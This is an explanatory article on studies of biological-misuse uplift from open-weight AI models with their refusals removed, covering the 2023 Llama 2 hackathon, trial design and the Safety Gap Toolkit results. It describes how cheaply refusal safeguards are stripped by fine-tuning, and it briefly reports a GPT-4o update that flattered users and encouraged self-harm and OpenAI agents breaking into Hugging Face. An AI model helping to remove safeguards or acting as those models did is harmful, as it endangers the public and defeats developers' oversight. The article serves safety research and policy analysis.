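# Open-weight AI models with safeguards removed: what studies of biological misuse show

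## What are open-weight models, and how is biological uplift measured?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters its developer has published, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Developers usually train their language models to decline requests for help with weapons, but someone who has downloaded a model can undo that training. Since 2023, when participants in a hackathon used an altered copy of Meta's Llama 2, researchers have studied how much such models would help someone trying to cause biological harm. Their findings differ a good deal, partly because the studies measure different things. Some count how often a model answers, others check whether the answers are right, and a very few observe people trying to do the work.

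### What publishing the weights allows

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file has the model. There are billions of weights, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and training adjusts them until together they hold the model's knowledge.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and customers send requests to the model through an app or a programming interface. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he said, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home". Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, because the developer keeps the training data and code private. The *International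 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, places them in the middle of a range from fully private to fully open models.

Having a model's weights lets people run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, adapt it to a language or trade that large developers neglect, and study its internals. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack.

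No one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

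It is less clear how many people could use a leading open-weight model. The largest need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect the risk from these models to sit mainly with well-resourced actors. Their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But Tech Against Terrorism, in its article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), calls size a logistics barrier that falls as soon as somebody with the means offers an altered model as an online service. Both can be right, because a small number of capable actors could alter and host a model that many others then use.

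### Three kinds of safeguard, and which of them survive a download

Developers try to prevent misuse at three different points, and publication affects each of them differently.

The most familiar safeguard is training a model to refuse requests that appear harmful. This behavior is stored in the weights, so it comes with the download, but it is easy to remove. In *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, the security research group FAR.AI and researchers led by the University of Waterloo tested 21 popular open-weight models and could alter every one to get past its protections. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this tedious.

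The provider of a closed model adds filters that check each request and answer, and its staff can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said that it had banned and reported accounts. It could do this because the conversations ran on a system it oversees. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, but the user can leave it switched off, and nobody monitors the conversations. The Next Web notes in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that Z.AI can guard the version of its GLM-5.2 model that it hosts, but those protections disappear once someone runs the weights on other hardware.

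In the third approach, the developer leaves texts on dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learns the material. This safeguard holds up best after the model is downloaded, because there are no suppressed answers to recover. However, Casper and colleagues describe a model without knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Someone might also train the missing knowledge back in. In addition, a filter strict enough to catch the dangerous texts tends to remove many harmless ones.

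Any determined user can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so testing the model as released is less informative than testing a stripped model, meaning one altered so that it no longer refuses. Few developers seem to test stripped models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation approaches suited to open release. One family met all four, and most met none.

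### Uplift is a difference between groups

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine and a library. When a model with its safeguards removed answers a dangerous question, how much the answer matters depends on what the person could have done without it.

In a hypothetical study of uplift, 200 people with a little college biology each get a day to plan a harmless laboratory project. Half of them, chosen at random, can use only the internet, while the other half can also use a model. Experts who don't know which group each plan came from then pass 10 of the 100 plans written without the model and 15 of the 100 written with it. The uplift is 5 percentage points or, as a ratio, 15/10 = 1.5.

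Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. But if nobody in the internet group succeeds and one person with the model does, the ratio is infinite. They treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that calls for the closest scrutiny. That seems sensible as a warning, but one success in a small study is weak evidence, so it helps to have the raw counts as well.

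They also want a condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model in the example wrote passing plans 15% of the time by itself, the people who used it were probably just handing in its work, and their own judgement added nothing.

If 10 of 100 people succeed at a task without a model and 15 of 100 succeed with one, the result is compatible with a true effect ranging from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 14. To detect a real difference between 10% and 15% in 95% of trials, a study would need roughly 1,100 people per group. About 30 per group would be enough to reliably detect a jump from 10% to 50%. Small studies can therefore rule out a dramatic effect but miss a modest one, and a finding of "no significant difference" often rules out only the dramatic effect. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to plan for 95% power and to claim safety only when the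 data show that any effect falls within limits the researchers set in advance.

A study's results also depend heavily on the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that evaluators have a lot of freedom in designing this group, that payment can change how hard people try, and that participants may break the rules or share information. A study whose control group may use only the internet measures what AI adds. Letting that group also use models that are already available brings the study closer to measuring marginal risk, which is the risk added by one further release.

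Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers have used it for any gain in human performance from AI, and the UK's AI safety institute has used it for help to bad actors. OpenAI, when it used the term, meant changes between versions of a model. The word also implies an improvement, although a trial can find no effect or a negative one.

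### The ladder of evidence

Studies of biological misuse fall into four levels. Each is harder and more expensive to run than the one before, and gives more evidence about real-world danger.

**The model complies.** The cheapest test sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it tries to answer. Tech Against Terrorism did this with 27 models and requests about terrorism in general. Two stripped models in the sample complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. That confirms that the refusals were gone, and leaves open whether the answers were any good. As the same article remarks, confident nonsense carries no uplift. (It does apply the word "uplift" to single answers, by comparing each with what a web search would return. No group of people attempted anything, so its finding that around a third of responses gave uplift is a finding about text.)

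**The answer is correct.** Tests at this level grade a model's answers using an answer key, an expert or another model. Scores have become very high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Many of these tests are proxy benchmarks, which use harmless or general biology questions in place of questions about dangerous skills. It is uncertain how well they measure those skills. Even a perfect score would not show whether a beginner would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer among right ones, or be able to act on the answers. The tests also include no comparison with a person who has only a search engine.

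**A person writes a better plan.** This is the first level that tests people, so it is the first that can measure uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran such a study at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group planned with a model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the next. Experts who did not know which group had written each plan scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Some plans written with the model were rated on a par with expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift over planning without the model only for the radiological scenarios, not for the biological ones.

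No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so any improvement in the revised plans could be partly due to the extra time. This problem does not affect the comparison between people who started with the model and people who never had it.

Other results at this level are mixed. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier RAND exercise with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, which found no significant difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a later study in which models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. Newer models may explain the change, though the report warns that small samples and unrepresentative participants limit the older studies. Experts also only estimate a plan's chance of success, and nobody tries the plan out.

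One way to measure biological uplift is to test whether AI helps people succeed at laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

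Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models did not help on the main measure. But with only nine successes in total, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the ratio between the groups could lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks and put the ratio for a typical task at about 1.4, with a range that also includes no effect. Based on the transcripts, one possible reason that high benchmark scores did not lead to better results is that the models frequently got genetic sequences and reagents wrong on the task that required exact ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

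The trial is the best public evidence of its kind, but it leaves a lot unproved. The models tested date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much stronger. They were also closed models, so the trial applies only by analogy to open-weight models with safeguards removed. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

For legal and ethical reasons, no study has participants carry out the dangerous work itself. Researchers use harmless stand-in tasks instead, and have to argue that success at these predicts success at the real thing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that researchers first specify who might do harm and how, then use that to decide what counts as uplift.

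### Why advice is only one part of the path

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test an agent, turn it into something usable and release it, all while avoiding detection. Some of this work requires hands-on skill, and the attacker would have to remain intent on causing mass harm throughout.

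Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, find this picture less reassuring than people suppose. They argue that models can already guide motivated users through the key elements of such a project, and that a model can explain in words much of the skill that supposedly can't be taught. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is some evidence against their view, at least for complete beginners using models from mid-2025.

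Suppose a project has five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole project then succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the chance of success at one stage to 90%, the total rises to between 5% and 6%, nearly double. Help with one stage is therefore not negligible just because the project has many stages. But if the attacker has no chance at some other stage, for instance because a supplier refuses the order, the total stays at zero however good the model's advice is.

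How much advice helps depends on the person. A novice may fail at several stages for reasons that advice cannot fix, while a trained biologist with a laboratory may lack only one piece of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate about whether novices or trained biologists gain more from AI. Gupta and colleagues and Hong and colleagues recruited only people near novice level for their trials.

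## What did the 2023 hackathon with an uncensored Llama 2 find?

In October 2023 Gopal and colleagues, from MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, posted a preprint titled *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They had asked 17 people to pretend to be bioterrorists and find out, with help from Llama 2, how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. A version of the model with its safeguards removed tried to answer almost everything. No participant obtained all the information they needed, although one came close.

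Critics, including several who share the authors' worries about AI, responded within days, and the authors revised the paper. The main complaint was that nobody in the study had attempted the task without the model, so the results couldn't show how much the model had helped.

### How the hackathon worked

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-author, had worked on a similar exercise a few months earlier. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes how three groups of three or four students with no scientific training questioned several chatbots about planning a biological attack. Like the hackathon, that exercise had no comparison with the internet. The hackathon narrowed the question to one open-weight model and one virus.

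The participants' knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level, and they spent one to three hours on the task. Each typed questions into two versions of Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, running side by side. One was Meta's standard version, and the other, called "Spicy", had its safeguards removed. Participants could use either model's answer to write their next question, and they could search the web for papers and other material that the models suggested but couldn't supply.

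Every participant therefore had both models and the web. The study compares how the two models responded to the same prompts. Its refusal figures are evidence about compliance, the lowest level of the ladder described earlier. Its findings on what participants learned are closer to those of a planning study, but it had no control group.

The organisers told participants to make their pretended malice as plain as possible. No real attacker would do that, and the instruction makes sense only if the standard model was meant to represent a model with effective safeguards. In 2023 people could often get past a model's refusals by inventing an innocent reason for a question. If the participants had done so, the standard model would have answered some of them, and the hackathon would have shown only that Llama 2's safeguards were weak. A developer could have replied that the next model's safeguards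 would be better.

The hackathon was meant to shed light on a future model whose safeguards nobody can fool. It used openly malicious requests, which are the easiest for safeguards to catch, so even Llama 2 could respond to them as a model with very good safeguards would. If a cheaply altered copy then answered the same requests, better refusal training would not have solved the problem.

I think the design does this job, but it also makes the gap between the two models about as wide as it could be. An attacker who didn't mention the motive could have learned a good deal of biology from the standard model, or from a closed one. One critic in the forum discussion guessed that people could phrase more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions innocently. Nobody measured that share, but the guess suggests a comparison that the study leaves out, between the stripped model and an ordinary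 model whose user lies.

To score the results, the authors privately worked out several routes by which someone might obtain the virus and listed the key information each route required. They then checked the participants' chat logs against the list.

### What the participants got

The standard model almost always refused, while the uncensored model almost always tried to answer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the uncensored model sometimes pointed out ethical and legal problems with a request.

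No participant obtained enough information to complete any of the routes. One came very close, according to the paper, though The Decoder reported this as "several participants". Several learned that obtaining the virus would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills, and the uncensored model also offered advice on other parts of an attack.

The authors attach some importance to whether an attack seems feasible. A person who spends two hours with a model and concludes that a biological attack is possible may be more likely to attempt one, even if it would take years. One author called this effect underappreciated in the forum discussion. The effect could well be real, but the hackathon is weak evidence for it, because people who had spent the same two hours reading about the virus online might have reached the same conclusion.

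Participants lost considerable time to the model's mistakes. It invented scientific facts and gave wrong citations, and people without the relevant expertise had to work out which answers to trust. The researchers also tried the uncensored model themselves and report that it could guide a user through the most accessible route in 30 minutes, if the user could recognise and ignore the inaccurate answers.

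That condition matters because somebody who can tell the right answers from the wrong ones already has much of the expertise that the model is supposed to provide. The authors had also written the checklist, so they knew what to ask for. When participants failed to find a key piece of information, the authors asked the stripped model directly to see whether it could provide it. This is a reasonable way to test what the model can produce, but it overstates what a novice would get from it. The 30-minute figure shouldn't be used in place of the result from the 17 participants, none of whom finished.

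All but one of the participants found the uncensored model more helpful than the standard one, which is unsurprising because the standard model refused nearly all their requests. We can't tell from their preference how either model would have compared with a search engine.

### What it cost to alter the model

According to the paper, training Llama-2-70B cost about $5 million. Removing its refusals with further training cost $200, and a second round of training on virology cost about $20. Together, the two rounds cost less than 0.005% as much as the original training.

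The large figure is plausible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimate that training the whole Llama 2 series cost about $6 million, based on the 3.3 million hours of processor time Meta used, at $1.80 an hour.

Most people couldn't alter a model themselves, whatever it costs, as some critics replied. But they don't need to, because others had already altered some open-weight models within days of their release, as Gopal and colleagues point out. The cost comparison has probably held up better than anything else in the paper. It shows how little money it takes to remove a released model's safeguards, and it doesn't depend on who took part in the hackathon or how the authors scored them.

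### The virology training that made no difference

The researchers then trained the stripped model further on openly available virology papers, which caused confusion. Critics objected that if the model had learned the dangerous material from those papers, the danger came from the papers and not from Meta's release of the weights.

The team answered that the extra training hadn't appreciably helped. One member explained in the forum discussion that they had expected a substantial improvement. They had included the step because they thought a motivated attacker would train a model on the literature instead of reading it. To check the effect, they had compared how much of the route to the virus the trained model revealed with how much they could get from the standard model by wording prompts to get around its refusals.

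A revised version of the paper, posted on 1 November 2023, says that the virology training did not appear to change overall performance, but it doesn't report the comparison. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn objected to this in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay mainly about how policy papers cite such research. According to the essay, the authors had edited the paper to escape a criticism without giving readers any way to check the new claim.

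The complaint is fair. The comparison, as the author described it, is also rather loose, because the two models differed in more than the virology training. One had been retrained to drop its refusals, while the other had only received cleverer prompts. Without scores, it's hard to say more than that $20 worth of training on papers produced no improvement the authors noticed. A bigger or better-designed effort might have had a different result.

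If training on papers does add little, then the stripped model's answers came from what Llama 2 had learned in its original training, and the objection about the source of the material is much weaker. But 1a3orn concluded from the same finding that a developer could leave virology out of a model and release it safely.

### Nobody tried it with a search engine

Gopal and colleagues write that online resources and scientific publications contain enough information to map out several feasible routes to the virus. They used such sources to make their checklist, so a person could in principle have found the items the stripped model supplied without using it. The study doesn't show how many items the participants would have found with a search engine in the same few hours.

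According to *Propaganda or Science*, a case against open weights would need to show that models provide information people can't easily get in other ways, and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. The hackathon couldn't test the first claim because it had no search-only group for comparison, and it couldn't test the second because it only looked at whether participants could get information.

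People disagreed about whether a group with the model would have done better than one without it. One critic in the forum discussion expected participants with only Google to do better, since Llama 2 made so many errors. Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio with some of the authors but was writing in a personal capacity, guessed the opposite. In *Public Weights?* (2023), he wrote that a group without the model would probably do quite a bit worse, because the model can pull scattered material together. A prediction market put the chance of that result at only 17%.

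Kaufman also identified what seems to be the underlying problem: the paper is unclear about which of two claims it is making. The first is that publishing weights lets other people remove the safeguards. The second is that current models, with their safeguards removed, already help people get the key information for causing a pandemic. He thought the paper had shown the first pretty well. But asking the model some questions would have been enough to show that. Only the second claim required a hackathon, and it also required a comparison group without the model.

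One author conceded much of this, writing that a control group using search would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it, and the author didn't explain why. The author also agreed that the study gives no reason to think the open models of the time significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The team was considering adding a control group afterwards. New participants might have picked up hints from the paper, which was already public, but the author argued that this would help the search group and so could not make the model look more dangerous than it was.

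They didn't concede that public availability settles the question. They wrote that they had never claimed models provide information people can't get elsewhere. Their argument was that models explain difficult material, answer follow-up questions and save people from combing through dozens of pages, and that people behave differently when something becomes easy. A commenter in the forum thread *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* made a similar point: small inconveniences put people off, so a tool that removes them can make matters worse even when the facts are easy to find online.

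This is a good argument against dismissing the risk just because the information is already on Google, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the experiment. If the danger is that the model saves people time and effort, the experiment needed a comparison group using a search engine to measure how much time the model saved.

A control group limited to a few hours with a search engine would also be a rather weak comparison, since an attacker could have months. Kaufman notes that outside a hackathon someone could take a biology class, read textbooks or pay experienced people to answer questions. 1a3orn would compare the stripped model with an ordinary model plus full access to virology texts, which is a much harder test. The stripped model might be more useful than a search engine but still add very little beyond what an ordinary model and those texts provide.

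Kapoor and colleagues later used a six-step framework for judging marginal risk to assess the paper and six other analyses of how people could misuse open models. In their assessment, Gopal and colleagues had identified the threat clearly, but had not established how much risk existed without open models or provided evidence that open models added to it. They judged six of the seven analyses incomplete, including this one. They stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but that it can't show an increase in risk by itself.

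One commenter in the same forum thread thought the missing control group was less of a problem than the lack of a limitations section proposing a follow-up with one. The commenter argued that readers can forgive a lot in a young field if researchers are open about it. Another thought the study, despite its flaws, was enough to justify temporary regulation while researchers looked for better evidence. Later trials did include people with only the internet. Besides the RAND exercise mentioned earlier, Peppin and colleagues describe an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, which found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4 either.

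### A private checklist and 17 people

The researchers kept their checklist private and left the detailed chat logs out of the paper, because publishing them could have helped somebody obtain the virus. That decision seems reasonable, but it means outsiders can't judge the central result, that the stripped model gave some participants "nearly all" of the key information, because they can't tell how much the missing items matter. If a checklist had ten items, nine of them in any textbook and the tenth requiring years of training to understand, a participant with the first nine would have nearly all the items but still be far from able to obtain the virus.

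The authors also controlled all of the scoring. Esvelt outlined the routes, created the checklist, helped test the exercise's feasibility beforehand, and drafted the paper. Other team members processed the logs. The authors favoured restrictions on releasing powerful models, which gives readers some reason to want a second opinion, though they also described themselves as long-standing supporters of open technology who regretted their findings. They offered to consider requests for more of the logs from readers with a legitimate interest. Independent experts could have scored the logs in confidence, which would have answered most of this objection without publishing anything dangerous.

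The study was also small. None of the 17 participants succeeded, but if the true success rate for people like them had been 16%, a group of this size would still have produced no successes about one time in 20. The study therefore can't rule out that a fair number of people would have succeeded. It's also hard to conclude much from the participant who came close, who may have had better training than the others, asked luckier questions, or found more on the web.

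### From Llama 2 to future models

The authors answered nearly all of these objections by saying they were mainly worried about future models. They write that the models of 2023 had arguably not yet reached the point where releasing them does more harm than good, but that "future models will."

According to *Propaganda or Science*, this makes the experiment irrelevant, because a claim about what later models will be able to do needs reasons behind it, and watching people struggle with Llama 2 doesn't provide them. One of the hackathon study's authors accepted part of the criticism, writing that they could perhaps have made the same case without a hackathon but thought a demonstration would make the point more clearly to policymakers.

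Applying the hackathon's result to later models assumes, among other things, that people can remove their safeguards as cheaply as they removed Llama 2's. The hackathon is decent evidence for that, and the tests of 21 open-weight models described earlier are better evidence. The hackathon gives weaker support to the abstract's broader warning about released models "no matter how robustly safeguarded", because it tested only refusal training and not the removal of dangerous texts from the training data.

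The inference also depends on later models knowing more and making fewer mistakes. The hackathon tested only one model at one time, so it provided no trend to extrapolate. Repeating the exercise with a smaller Llama 2 would at least have provided a second data point. Still, the prediction that models would improve appears to have been a good one, judging by the virology scores that closed models had reached by 2025.

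The hardest part is showing that a more knowledgeable model would let unskilled people do things they otherwise couldn't. One author asked sceptics whether they would also bet that language models will have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical or general biology research over the next three to ten years. Anyone who wouldn't has to explain why weapons work should be different. This seems a strong reply to people who say the risk is zero.

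It is weaker against people who say the risk is small, or no greater than the risk from other useful tools. 1a3orn made this point by rewriting the paper's paragraph about how models simplify information so that it described Google search instead. The new version reads just as well, and hardly anyone would conclude from it that governments should ban search engines. A commenter under the essay, who favours open release, expected AI to become useful for making bioweapons, but noted that paper and electric light are useful for that too. This commenter wanted evidence that AI helps more with weapons than with other work. Another replied that what matters is whether a model helps attackers more than it helps defenders. The hackathon provides no evidence on either question.

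Forecasts about novices have since had one real test, a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27% of the participants with models would complete the core sequence of tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. Both groups fell well short of these forecasts, and the participants with models did no better on this measure than those without. One trial with so few successes can't show that Gopal and colleagues were wrong about future models, but it suggests that informed people can overestimate how much a model helps with hands-on laboratory work.

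The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't distinguished clearly enough between current and future models, and they changed some of the wording. In the first abstract, they warned about releasing the weights of "advanced" models, while in the revised one they specify future, more capable models. The first abstract also said that releases would spread the *knowledge* needed to acquire pandemic agents, but the revised one says *capabilities*. This change is harder to explain. It arguably makes the claim bigger, since a person can know how to do something without being able to do it, and the hackathon had tested only what people could find out. The researchers also kept their proposal to make developers who release weights liable for catastrophes that result. The case for that policy depends much more on the forecast than on what the 17 participants did.

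## Does removing refusals add knowledge or only willingness to answer?

The altered Llama 2 in the 2023 hackathon answered almost everything that the standard version refused. It may not have known any more than the standard version, and the hackathon could not show whether it did. In 2025 researchers at FAR.AI measured willingness and knowledge separately in eleven open-weight models. Removing refusals made most of the models far more willing to answer but left their measured knowledge of biology almost unchanged. The extra willingness matters less for models that already refused few requests, which is true of many recent open-weight models.

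### Why the knowledge survives refusal training

A language model learns most of its biology early in training, when it is trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Predicting a virology textbook well requires learning some virology. Refusal training comes later and is much smaller. The developer gives the model examples of harmful requests, rewards replies that decline them, and adjusts the weights until the model reliably declines.

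Refusal training changes how a model responds to requests that look harmful. It puts little pressure on the model to lose the underlying knowledge, because a model that declines earns the same reward whether or not it could have answered. Developers also have some reason to preserve that knowledge, because they want their models to keep helping students and doctors, whose ordinary questions draw on much of the same biology.

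So there is good reason to expect a model with its refusals removed to have the same knowledge as the released model. But further training on biology may well add knowledge. OpenAI tried to do this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), where it trained its gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in that field.

### Testing knowledge and willingness separately

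Removing a model's refusals can raise its score on a biology test without adding any knowledge, if the test counts refusals as wrong answers. Suppose a model refuses half the questions but would answer them as accurately as the rest. Its score will be half what it would be if it answered every question, and removing the refusals will double it.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using a different set of questions for each measurement. They tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights), before and after removing refusals.

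The researchers measured knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. Models rarely refuse such questions. In case a model did refuse, the researchers ignored what it wrote and looked at the probability it gave to the letters A to D as the start of its reply. They counted the most likely letter as its answer, so they could score even a model that was about to refuse.

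The researchers measured willingness with 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons. A language model wrote the requests, and a safety filter removed those it classified as harmless. An automated judge assessed whether each response complied. The test had no answer key because the researchers didn't want to publish one, so it can't distinguish correct answers from ones that are confident but made up.

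Developers have also begun to distinguish unwillingness to answer from lack of knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a new model with twelve open ones, generally counts a response as a refusal only if it explicitly expresses unwillingness. Wrong or garbled answers are marked wrong.

### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. They estimate it by multiplying accuracy by compliance rate, and they call the difference between the stripped and released models the safety gap.

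A hypothetical model is right on 70% of the questions it answers. As released, it complies with 5% of harmful requests, so it answers 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% of them correctly. If someone removes its refusals and compliance rises to 95%, it answers 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% correctly, 19 times as many, even though its knowledge has not changed.

If the removal also damages the model and accuracy falls to 60%, the figure is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%, still more than 16 times the original. Accuracy would have to fall below 4% before the stripped model became less useful to an attacker than the released one. So when the released model refuses nearly everything, moderate damage from the removal offers very little protection.

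### What happened to the Llama and Qwen models

The clearest case is the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which as released complied with almost none of the biological weapons requests but got 73% of the multiple-choice questions right. After one method of removing refusals, it complied with 98% of the requests and got 74% of the questions right.

The researchers tried two ways of deliberately removing refusals. The table shows the results for further training, which succeeded in removing them at every model size. The last column is the product of the published accuracy and compliance scores.

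| Model (parameters) | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Effective dangerous capability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% |
| Llama, 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% |
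| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 38% → 23% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 50% → 53% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 32% → 74% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 16% → 78% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 18% → 77% |

Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points under both kinds of removal for every model except the smallest Qwen. That model was also the only one that became less compliant. It had refused almost nothing before, and the extra training seems to have just made it worse.

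This is strong evidence that removing refusals adds no knowledge of the kind the benchmark covers. It is weaker evidence that refusal training erases none, because the researchers didn't test the models before that training. It might have erased some knowledge that removing refusals didn't restore. Harmless questions also can't show whether a model has forgotten something specifically dangerous. But a model that refuses every request about biological weapons and still answers nearly three-quarters of the biology questions correctly has clearly kept a great deal of knowledge.

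Dombrowski and colleagues also trained the models on harmless data, to imitate ordinary adaptation of a model. Compliance with the weapons requests still rose sharply in most cases, to 86% in one test of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A company could therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to and then offer the model to the public. The rise in compliance also suggests that refusal training makes only a shallow change to what the model has otherwise learned.

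### Larger models and wider gaps

Among Llama models with their refusals removed, effective dangerous capability rises from 33% at 1 billion parameters to 68% at 405 billion. Part of the increase comes from knowledge, as accuracy rises from 57% to 85%. The rest comes from the larger models answering more often, because refusal removal was less complete in the smallest models.

The accuracy scores probably understate the gap in knowledge between the large and small models. With four options, a model with no knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. If a model guesses at random whenever it lacks the answer, a score of 57% means that it has the answer to about 43% of the questions, and a score of 85% means about 80%. By that estimate, the largest Llama has nearly twice as much of the tested knowledge as the smallest. Guessing also inflates the measure of effective dangerous capability, on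 which a stripped model with no knowledge of biology would still score about 25%.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger. Their results generally support this, with some irregularities, but the gap widens for more than one reason. In the Qwen family, much of the widening occurs because the larger released models refuse more often. Before safeguards were removed, the 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with 75% of the requests and the 72-billion-parameter model with 21%. Better refusals widen the gap even when the model is no more dangerous without them. The gap measures how much the refusals were blocking, so the score after removal is a better guide to what an attacker could get.

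The released models' scores can be badly misleading about how much the models know. The Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters look about equally safe as released, scoring 0% and 3%, though the larger one knows considerably more. According to the same paper, Meta had reported testing Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without publishing its methods or results, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations of its models.

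### The damage that some removal does

A model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly after its writing has deteriorated, so the researchers also asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rate the answers.

Removing refusals by further training lowered every model's rating by 5 to 23 percentage points, and larger models generally lost less. The 8-billion-parameter Llama fell the most, from 93% to 70%, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama fell from 97% to 92%. The other removal method lowered most models' ratings by two points or less, so the loss of quality is a side effect of particular techniques rather than a necessary result of removing refusals.

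The formula leaves all this out. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama's biology answers got worse in the same proportion as its trivia answers, its effective dangerous capability after further training would be nearer 40% than 53%. Nobody checked whether they did. Trivia answers are short, and the alteration might degrade long technical explanations more or less than it degrades short answers.

A larger problem with multiplying the two scores is that they come from different questions. The product is meaningful only if a model that gets 73% on harmless multiple-choice questions would also be right about 73% of the time when it answers an open-ended request about a weapon. That seems optimistic, since an open-ended request offers no list of options. The researchers accept that their estimate may be too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions. Their shorter account for FAR.AI, *A Toolkit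 for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (2025), adds that their datasets are deliberately small and may not fully reveal what a model can do. The product is a poor forecast of how many weapons questions a model with its safeguards removed would get right, but it works reasonably well for comparing two versions of one model, because these errors should be similar for both.

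### Whether newer models behave the same way

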